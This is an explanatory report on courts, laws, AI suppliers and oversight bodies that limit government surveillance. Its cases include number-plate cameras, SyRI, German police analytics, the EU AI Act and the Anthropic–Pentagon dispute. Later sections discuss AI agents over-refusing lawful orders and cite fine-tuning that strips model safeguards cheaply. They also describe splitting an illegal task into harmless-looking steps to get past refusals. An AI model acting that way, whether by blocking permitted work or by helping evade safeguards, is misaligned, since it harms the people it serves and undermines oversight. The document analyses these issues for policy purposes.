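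The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with bipartisan support in 2024 to close the gap, but the Senate never voted on it. The executive branch's 2024 framework for commercially available information leaves much to each agency. It provides for extra protection of sensitive data but, as Just Security points out, doesn't name location data as sensitive. Each agency also decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information.

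Regulators have restricted some sellers of location data. The Federal Trade Commission found that Gravy Analytics, a leading supplier to government, gathered more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. The commission's order bars the company and its subsidiary Venntel from selling sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement.

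### Conflicting rulings on number-plate cameras

Number-plate readers resemble the beeper in *Knotts* in that they record cars on public roads, but they also resemble the phone location records in *Carpenter*, because police can search the photographs afterwards for someone they had no reason to watch at the time. In October 2026, a federal judge and a Californian judge reached opposite conclusions about such searches within two days of each other.

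The federal case began when Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy parked beside an Oklahoma highway, saw Melisa Kyle drive past in a car with California plates. According to Judge Sara Hill, he looked her up in Flock's database only because of the plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his grounds, although he had seen no violation and had no evidence to justify an investigation. The search returned more than 50 sightings from the previous month. Alaniz later stopped Kyle, gave her a warning and, when she refused a search, held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine in the car.

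On 1 October Hill ruled that the database search had violated the Fourth Amendment. She accepted that cameras reveal less than phones. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that she answered the argument about public roads by saying that people also carry their phones where anyone can see them. She was troubled that police could record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the records later for any purpose.

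The number of locations in these cases varies enormously, and doesn't by itself explain the results.

| Case | What police obtained | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Signals from a beeper | One journey | No |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 12,898 phone locations | 127 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Up to about 60 phone locations, at one every two minutes | About two hours | Yes |
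| *Kyle* (2026) | More than 50 sightings of a car | About a month | Yes, according to one district judge |

Judge Hill threw out the evidence against Kyle less than five months after the search. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the stop. The evidence might therefore stay excluded even if an appeals court rejects her reasoning about the cameras. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no cameras were removed because of it.

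The next day Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed a lawsuit against San José, which lets police search data from about 500 plate readers without a warrant. The challengers relied on California's constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and explicitly protects privacy. El-Hajj followed a 2024 state appeals decision about streetlight cameras in San Diego, which held that people know cameras may film them on city streets (AP News, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, 2026). He did not accept that the number of cameras made San José's network different. The challengers argue that he ignored the Supreme Court's concern with what many separate records reveal together (Nishar and Crocker, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, 2026). They are appealing (Cedar News, *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss*, 2026).

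Most judges have sided with the police. In January 2026 a federal judge found that 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, were not extensive enough to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. That case is also on appeal. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis reasoned that a plate reader shows a car only at one moment, and that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock's abilities.

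The judges disagree mainly about whether to consider each photograph separately or everything an officer can retrieve with one search. Hill's approach fits better with *Carpenter*, where each phone-tower record also covered only one moment. Lewis is right that he had to decide the case on existing facts. But if a network becomes unconstitutional only once it is dense enough, police can keep expanding it until a judge says they have gone too far, and by then they may depend on it. The law professor Matthew Tokson expects more courts to follow Hill. His *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) also notes that defenders of the cameras cite studies suggesting that they reduce car theft.

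A warrant requirement would have exceptions, especially for emergencies. In May 2025, Texas officers searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. If that was true, officers might not have needed a warrant even under Hill's approach.

Elected councils have so far cut back the cameras more than judges have. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts, according to Tokson. San José's council reduced the time police may keep the data from a year to 30 days. If traffic is constant, that cuts the number of stored records by about 92 percent. However, a 30-day limit would still have preserved most of what Alaniz found out about Kyle.

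### The end of SyRI

The clearest example of a programme ended by a court is Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) in the Netherlands. It let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debt and benefit records. A model then picked out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued in 2018.

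On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 requires the state to strike a fair balance between a measure's benefits and its intrusion on private life. The government had kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that cheats would otherwise adapt. The judges couldn't check how the model worked, and the people it flagged usually didn't know about it. The court held that without more transparency and safeguards, the government had not shown that the balance was fair.

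The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended about five and a half years after its detailed legal rules took effect and two years after the lawsuit began. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and its judgment did not ban fraud scoring. The case also did not cover the tax authority's separate model for childcare benefits. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that allows public bodies, and in some cases private ones, to pool data against organised crime and fraud.

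### Police data analysis in Germany

Three years later Germany's highest court considered software that searches across police databases, including Palantir's system in the state of Hesse. JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023) explains that two state laws allowed police to link previously unconnected databases and search them together. Hesse had changed its law in July 2018. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used the technology, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*.

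On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the parts of laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to use automated data analysis to prevent future crimes (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The judges treated the analysis as a separate intrusion, even if the police had collected every record lawfully, because linking the records can produce new knowledge about a person. The analysis can also draw in people who have done nothing to attract attention.

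Under the court's test, police need a stronger reason the more kinds of data they may include and the more open-ended the analysis is. The most intrusive analysis is allowed only when there is an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. If police have evidence that a particular group is planning an armed attack, they could search widely for its members, but they could not run the same search on everybody to see who resembles an attacker. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must narrow the data or the methods, for example by excluding witnesses' records.

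Hamburg's provision became void immediately. GFF, a group that campaigns for civil liberties, had filed its complaint 27 months earlier, according to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. Hesse could keep using its system under restrictions and had until 30 September to change its law. Chief Justice Stephan Harbarth said states could still create a legal basis for such analysis. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced the same day that he would create one for his state's planned system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

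The federal government and the states have since produced a variety of rules, and two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints (Bäuerle, 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Police in several states use automated analysis, and federal bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police (Rohrbach, 2026, *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*). A separate draft would let criminal investigators search by face and other biometric features and analyse linked data. Brüning (2026) objects in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* that the draft's thresholds are too low and that investigators would not need a judge's approval.

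The judgment gave legislatures detailed advice on making analysis less intrusive, especially by limiting which databases police may include. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) finds that legislatures have made surprisingly little use of this advice. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues that the laws are unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search, because police permanently pool data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders without limits on whose data goes in or how long it stays. If the court agreed, governments would have to change how they build these systems as well as when officers may use them.

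### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI outright rather than leaving them to be challenged in court. Three of these bans limit powers that linked data and cheap surveillance make possible.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life | Assessments for a specific lawful purpose, using relevant data |
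| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Helping people assess a suspect when objective facts already link the suspect to a crime |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Identifying people as they pass | Searches for certain victims and missing people, serious imminent threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

Under the EU's AI Act, a city could not cut someone's housing benefit because a model gave her a low score based on her friends or parking fines, but it could still score her claim for fraud using records relevant to the claim. Police can use live face recognition under an exception to the Act's ban only if national law permits it and, except in emergencies, a judge or independent authority has approved it in advance. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security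 purposes.

The exceptions in the EU's AI Act leave room for argument. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. Civil liberties groups said this broke the Act. But the Act's ban covers identification in real time, and milder rules apply when police compare photographs well after an event. That difference may matter little to a protester who is identified a week later instead of on the day.

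The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most other government uses that could seriously affect people, including fraud scoring for benefits, count as high-risk and remain legal. Automated police analysis tools are usually high-risk too, according to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026). Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before first use, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

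These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency could therefore spend years using a system that the law already classes as high-risk before the duties apply to it.

### Proof, secrecy and delay

To sue in an American federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, which is hard when the harm is an entry in a database. The credit agency TransUnion used software that checked customers' first and last names against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A class action covered 8,185 people whom the software had wrongly flagged. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could seek damages.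 The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. A person wrongly flagged by a government office could face the same obstacle if the office has not yet acted on the match.

Secrecy can make a real injury impossible to prove. The Wikimedia Foundation sued the NSA in 2015 over its surveillance of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case because a proper defence would have required the government to reveal state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023. Companies can also use trade secrecy to keep people from learning why a model flagged them, a practice Katyal calls "information insulation".

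Secrecy can also count against the government, as it did over SyRI and in the West Virginia Medicaid case, where the contractor's failure to explain its algorithm decided the result. Whether secrecy helps or hurts the government depends partly on who has to prove what. Wikimedia had to show that the NSA had intercepted its communications, while the Dutch state had to justify an intrusion that its own law plainly allowed. The German court could consider Hamburg's law before police had used it on anyone, so no complainant had to show that she was in the system.

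Challengers who win in a lower court may still have to wait for relief while the government appeals. The Supreme Court let SAVE and DOGE's access to Social Security data resume before deciding whether either was lawful. Judges have good reasons to pause a lower court's order, since that court may be wrong and stopping a lawful programme also does harm. But waiting does more harm when the software is fast. A system that sends 20,000 notices a week, as Robodebt did, would send about two million during a two-year appeal.

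### When courts do end a programme

Several programmes ended after people sued. SyRI shut down completely, Hamburg's police never used their system under the law that the court struck down, and Australia gave up averaging during litigation.

American courts have also helped end a large programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. The next month Congress passed a law ending bulk collection, and it later shut down the narrower programme that replaced it. The ACLU's case could go ahead because Edward Snowden had leaked an order for its phone company's records, which allowed the ACLU to show that records of its own calls had been collected.

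In most of these cases, challengers could contest one central programme with a known legal basis, so a single judgment could affect everyone it covered. Plate readers are harder to stop because thousands of police forces search the data, and a defendant who successfully challenges a search usually keeps the evidence out of only one trial.

Judgments can also influence programmes that never reach a court, because government lawyers read them. The IRS's chief counsel lost his post after he refused a mass request for addresses that he considered unlawful. But a year later the IRS still had a court order against it and had released only a small fraction of the addresses immigration officers wanted.

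When a government rebuilds a system under a new law, it at least has to propose the law in public and persuade a legislature to pass it. Germany's legislatures have had to specify which data police may combine and when. Opponents can challenge those rules in court, and have already challenged two of the new laws.

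## Limits set by AI suppliers, system design and oversight bodies

Even a government acting legally needs software, and the company that makes it can refuse to sell it for some purposes. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models without two restrictions. The administration then tried to exclude the company from government work.

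### Anthropic's two restrictions

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, a special version of the model called Claude Gov and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that these limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce them.

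In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

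Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said current models were too unreliable to control them.

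The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and several did so within hours. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. In the supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

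### Two statutes and two rulings

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had used two different laws, which it had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | Subverting a national security system | Manipulating an information technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
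| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no evidence that it was an adversary. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. They also gave up part of what Hegseth had announced by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

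The Washington court had already refused to pause the other designation in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and the company had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, so the military could not be sure that the model would work when needed.

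Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes more of the reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found the company's lack of a remote switch irrelevant because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deception and sabotage, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

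Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon mainly wanted the contract term, as Katsas held, and that officials did not really expect sabotage, as Lin found. But under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, they did not need to expect it. Almost every AI company trains restrictions into its models and replaces old models with new ones, so the ruling could give the Pentagon a similar case against many other suppliers.

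*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed its petition on 13 October. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because that court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, its restrictions may now have little effect, because a Pentagon official said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

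### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, one of those suppliers, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main terms, including changes the company announced on 2 March.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
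| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | Not part of the dispute | AI may not take high-stakes decisions that legally require human approval |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, company-run filters, cloud access and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this did not rule out using data from brokers, which Amodei had objected to. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to change the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the service. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar,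 said the original wording had left legitimate questions about legal surveillance unanswered. He added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

The revised wording is still open to dispute because it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst could, for example, ask the model to look for foreign spies in a purchased file of 50 million Americans' phone locations. The model would have to examine the Americans' records, but the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the spies.

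OpenAI can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could, because it controls how its model runs in the cloud and can update the filters that look for prohibited uses. This control also gives it more power to interrupt the military's work, which the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would do. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves. If the memo also covers filters, OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to tighten them.

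### Whether a company should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court took a similar view, stating that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to serve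 a government because it dislikes the party in power.

Amodei replies that a use can be lawful even if neither voters nor legislators ever approved it. Congress has never voted to let the military use AI to analyse purchased records of millions of Americans. It also has not forbidden this, though the House tried to in 2024.

Thayer's argument is persuasive for operations abroad, where voters can judge the results and replace the president. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, because officials could use it against the voters, journalists and opponents who are supposed to hold them accountable. But a supplier's contract is an unreliable way to protect those people, because the company can drop its restrictions to win business and the customer can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. If Congress wrote both restrictions into law, they would bind every supplier and would no longer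 be a private veto.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A model that refuses only what the law already forbids is easier to defend. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break important laws even if their superiors order them to. Such agents would restore some of the protection lost when software replaces officials who might have refused. In principle, the Pentagon should not object, since it asked only for lawful uses.

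The difficulty is deciding what is lawful. Federal law forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, so a White House AI agent ordered to arrange an audit of a named senator should refuse. The legality of the mass request for immigrants' addresses was much less clear, and judges were still arguing about it more than a year later. In a case like that, the agent could ask an official outside the chain of command. Relying on the administration's lawyers would let the president change what the agent refused by getting a new legal opinion, while relying on the developer's reading of the law would give the company its veto back.

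A regulator could test such an agent by giving it illegal orders mixed with similar but lawful ones, and would need to measure both how often it obeys the illegal orders and how often it refuses the lawful ones. Suppose an agency's agents receive a million orders a day, of which ten are clearly illegal. If the agents refuse 90 percent of the illegal orders and 0.1 percent of the lawful ones, they will block nine illegal orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, and officials would soon want to switch the refusals off. A dishonest official could also divide an illegal job into steps that look harmless, for example by asking one agent to list protesters and another to find errors in their tax returns.

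Refusals can also be easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by training it further on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents. An agency with its own copy of a model could do something similar or replace the model. Inspectors could compare the model in use with an approved copy, but only if the agency had to give them access.

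Some AI companies already publish rules that restrict the use of their models to concentrate power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is taken openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said in 2025 that the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

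These rules are better suited to preventing a coup than to preventing executive aggrandisement, where each step is legal. A request for an AI agent to draft one regulation or link two databases may contain no sign that the work would help someone escape accountability. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so outsiders can't assume that a model built for the military follows the same rules.

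### Building limits into data systems

The people who design a database can make some abuses harder whichever AI model an agency uses.

| Design | What it makes harder | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Hiding or altering the record of a search | A search with a false or vague reason |
| Approval for each search | Searching large numbers of people at once | Searches that a careless or compliant reviewer approves |
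| Separate databases | Searching everything with one login | Linkage on the orders of someone senior |
| Privacy-preserving matching | Seeing the records of people who don't match | Any use of the records that do match |

A tamper-evident log depends on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the code of the previous entry, so if somebody deletes entry 500, the code in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. An administrator could hide the deletion by recalculating every later code. The agency therefore regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, such as a court, which can detect a rewritten log by comparing it with the code it received.

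Activity logs help oversight only if officials cannot use a system without being logged. In April 2025 a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board alleged that DOGE staff had asked for accounts that would leave no record of their activity. The agency denied giving DOGE access to its systems.

Requiring human approval for each search deliberately restores some of the labour that software saves. If a reviewer had spent five minutes on each of the 1.28 million people whose addresses immigration officers requested from the IRS, the work would have taken about 107,000 hours. The requirement no longer provides this protection if the agency lets another program approve the searches.

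The FBI's experience shows how much such rules can matter. The FBI can search for Americans in messages that intelligence agencies collect while monitoring foreigners abroad. In 2021 and 2022 it stopped including these messages in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to official figures, searches for Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. One investigation into cyberattacks accounted for nearly two million of the earlier searches, but even without those, the total fell by roughly nine-tenths. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that the FBI had used a filtering tool without counting it as a search, so some of the official figures may be too low.

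Databases can exchange information while staying separate. Estonia's public registers do this through a system called X-Road, and for many of their records, Estonians can look up online which public bodies have opened them. But a government can order agencies to merge their data, as Trump did in March 2025 with an executive order against "information silos".

Privacy-preserving matching lets two agencies find the people they have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose a public rule turns Anna Kowalska's taxpayer number into 4. The tax office secretly chooses the power 3 and the benefits office the power 7, and after each calculation both keep only the remainder from dividing by 23. The tax office calculates 4³, which leaves 18, and sends that to the benefits office, which calculates 18⁷ and gets 6. The benefits office calculates 4⁷, which leaves 8, and sends that to the tax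 office, which calculates 8³ and also gets 6. The results agree, so both offices have her record. A taxpayer number that the rule turns into 9 would give 18 instead of 6. Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither office can work backwards to find the people who don't match.

This method would have done little to protect the immigrants whose addresses the IRS disclosed, because they were the matches. It also works best with exact identifiers. Versions that tolerate misspelled names usually reveal more about the people in the files.

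### Inspectors general, privacy boards and legislatures

Someone independent has to read the logs, and in the United States this is often an inspector general, an auditor who works within an agency but also reports to Congress. Inspectors general can see most of an agency's records, demand documents from outsiders and publish their findings, but they cannot order the agency to stop what it is doing. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, for example, reconstructed how the IRS had matched addresses for immigration officers.

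On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed inspectors general at many major agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. *Corruption* (Vincent, 2026) puts the number at 17. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule therefore mainly delays a dismissal.

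Inspector general offices have also lost staff and money. The average office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). In 2025 the administration put funding for the inspectors' joint council on hold, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). Independence is not the only problem, as the same article describes flaws that Congress's auditors found in how inspectors general are themselves overseen. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings.

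One acting inspector general is much more positive, calling this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud, according to Newhouse's (2026) article on a government accounting conference. Both accounts could be right. An office may get plenty of support for catching people who cheat the government, which extends the executive's reach, while doing less to investigate the government's own leaders, the only part of this work that checks the executive.

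The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programmes. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection a year later. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member. It needs three to take formal decisions. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security moved to close its civil rights office, which had investigated complaints about the department.

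Congress can demand documents, withhold money and change the law, but the majority party decides whether it does. The House Democrats who asked how Trump used Grok could request a briefing but could not force the White House to give one.

Supporters of stronger oversight want oversight bodies to have their own AI tools, which could be cheap. If each of the 12 million number-plate searches in EFF's logs takes 100 tokens, the cheapest GPT-6 model could process them all for about $120 and flag those that mention a protest or give no proper reason. People would still have to investigate the flagged searches.

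Access is a bigger obstacle for auditors than cost. An auditor needs a legal right to complete, machine-readable logs and an AI supplier that the executive can't cut off. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive agency that buys for the government, to offer Claude to Congress and the courts as well as to civilian agencies. When Trump turned against the company six months later, the GSA immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. An oversight body that gets its tools through the executive could lose them in the same way.

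### Measured effects of audits and registers

The best evidence on audits comes from studies of corruption. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken (2007) told randomly chosen villages that government auditors were certain to examine their road projects, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. Missing spending in those villages fell by eight percentage points. In Brazil, where the government chose towns to audit by lottery, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent, mainly because officials feared legal punishment. Auditors who can only publish a report may therefore have less effect.

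Publicity alone can lead suppliers to correct faults when customers have a choice. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that three companies' face-analysis software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. A follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three had reduced their error rates for those women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two competitors that the original audit had not named had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 percent for the same group. The comparison was not randomised, but the difference is large. A ministry may find bad publicity easier to ignore, because people claiming benefits can't switch to another provider.

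Disclosure rules also need somebody to enforce them. New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software. Britain made its register of government algorithms compulsory for central departments in 2024. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since the change, though more entries have appeared since the report. Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch government also run public registers, but nobody appears to have measured whether listing a system makes officials change or abandon it.
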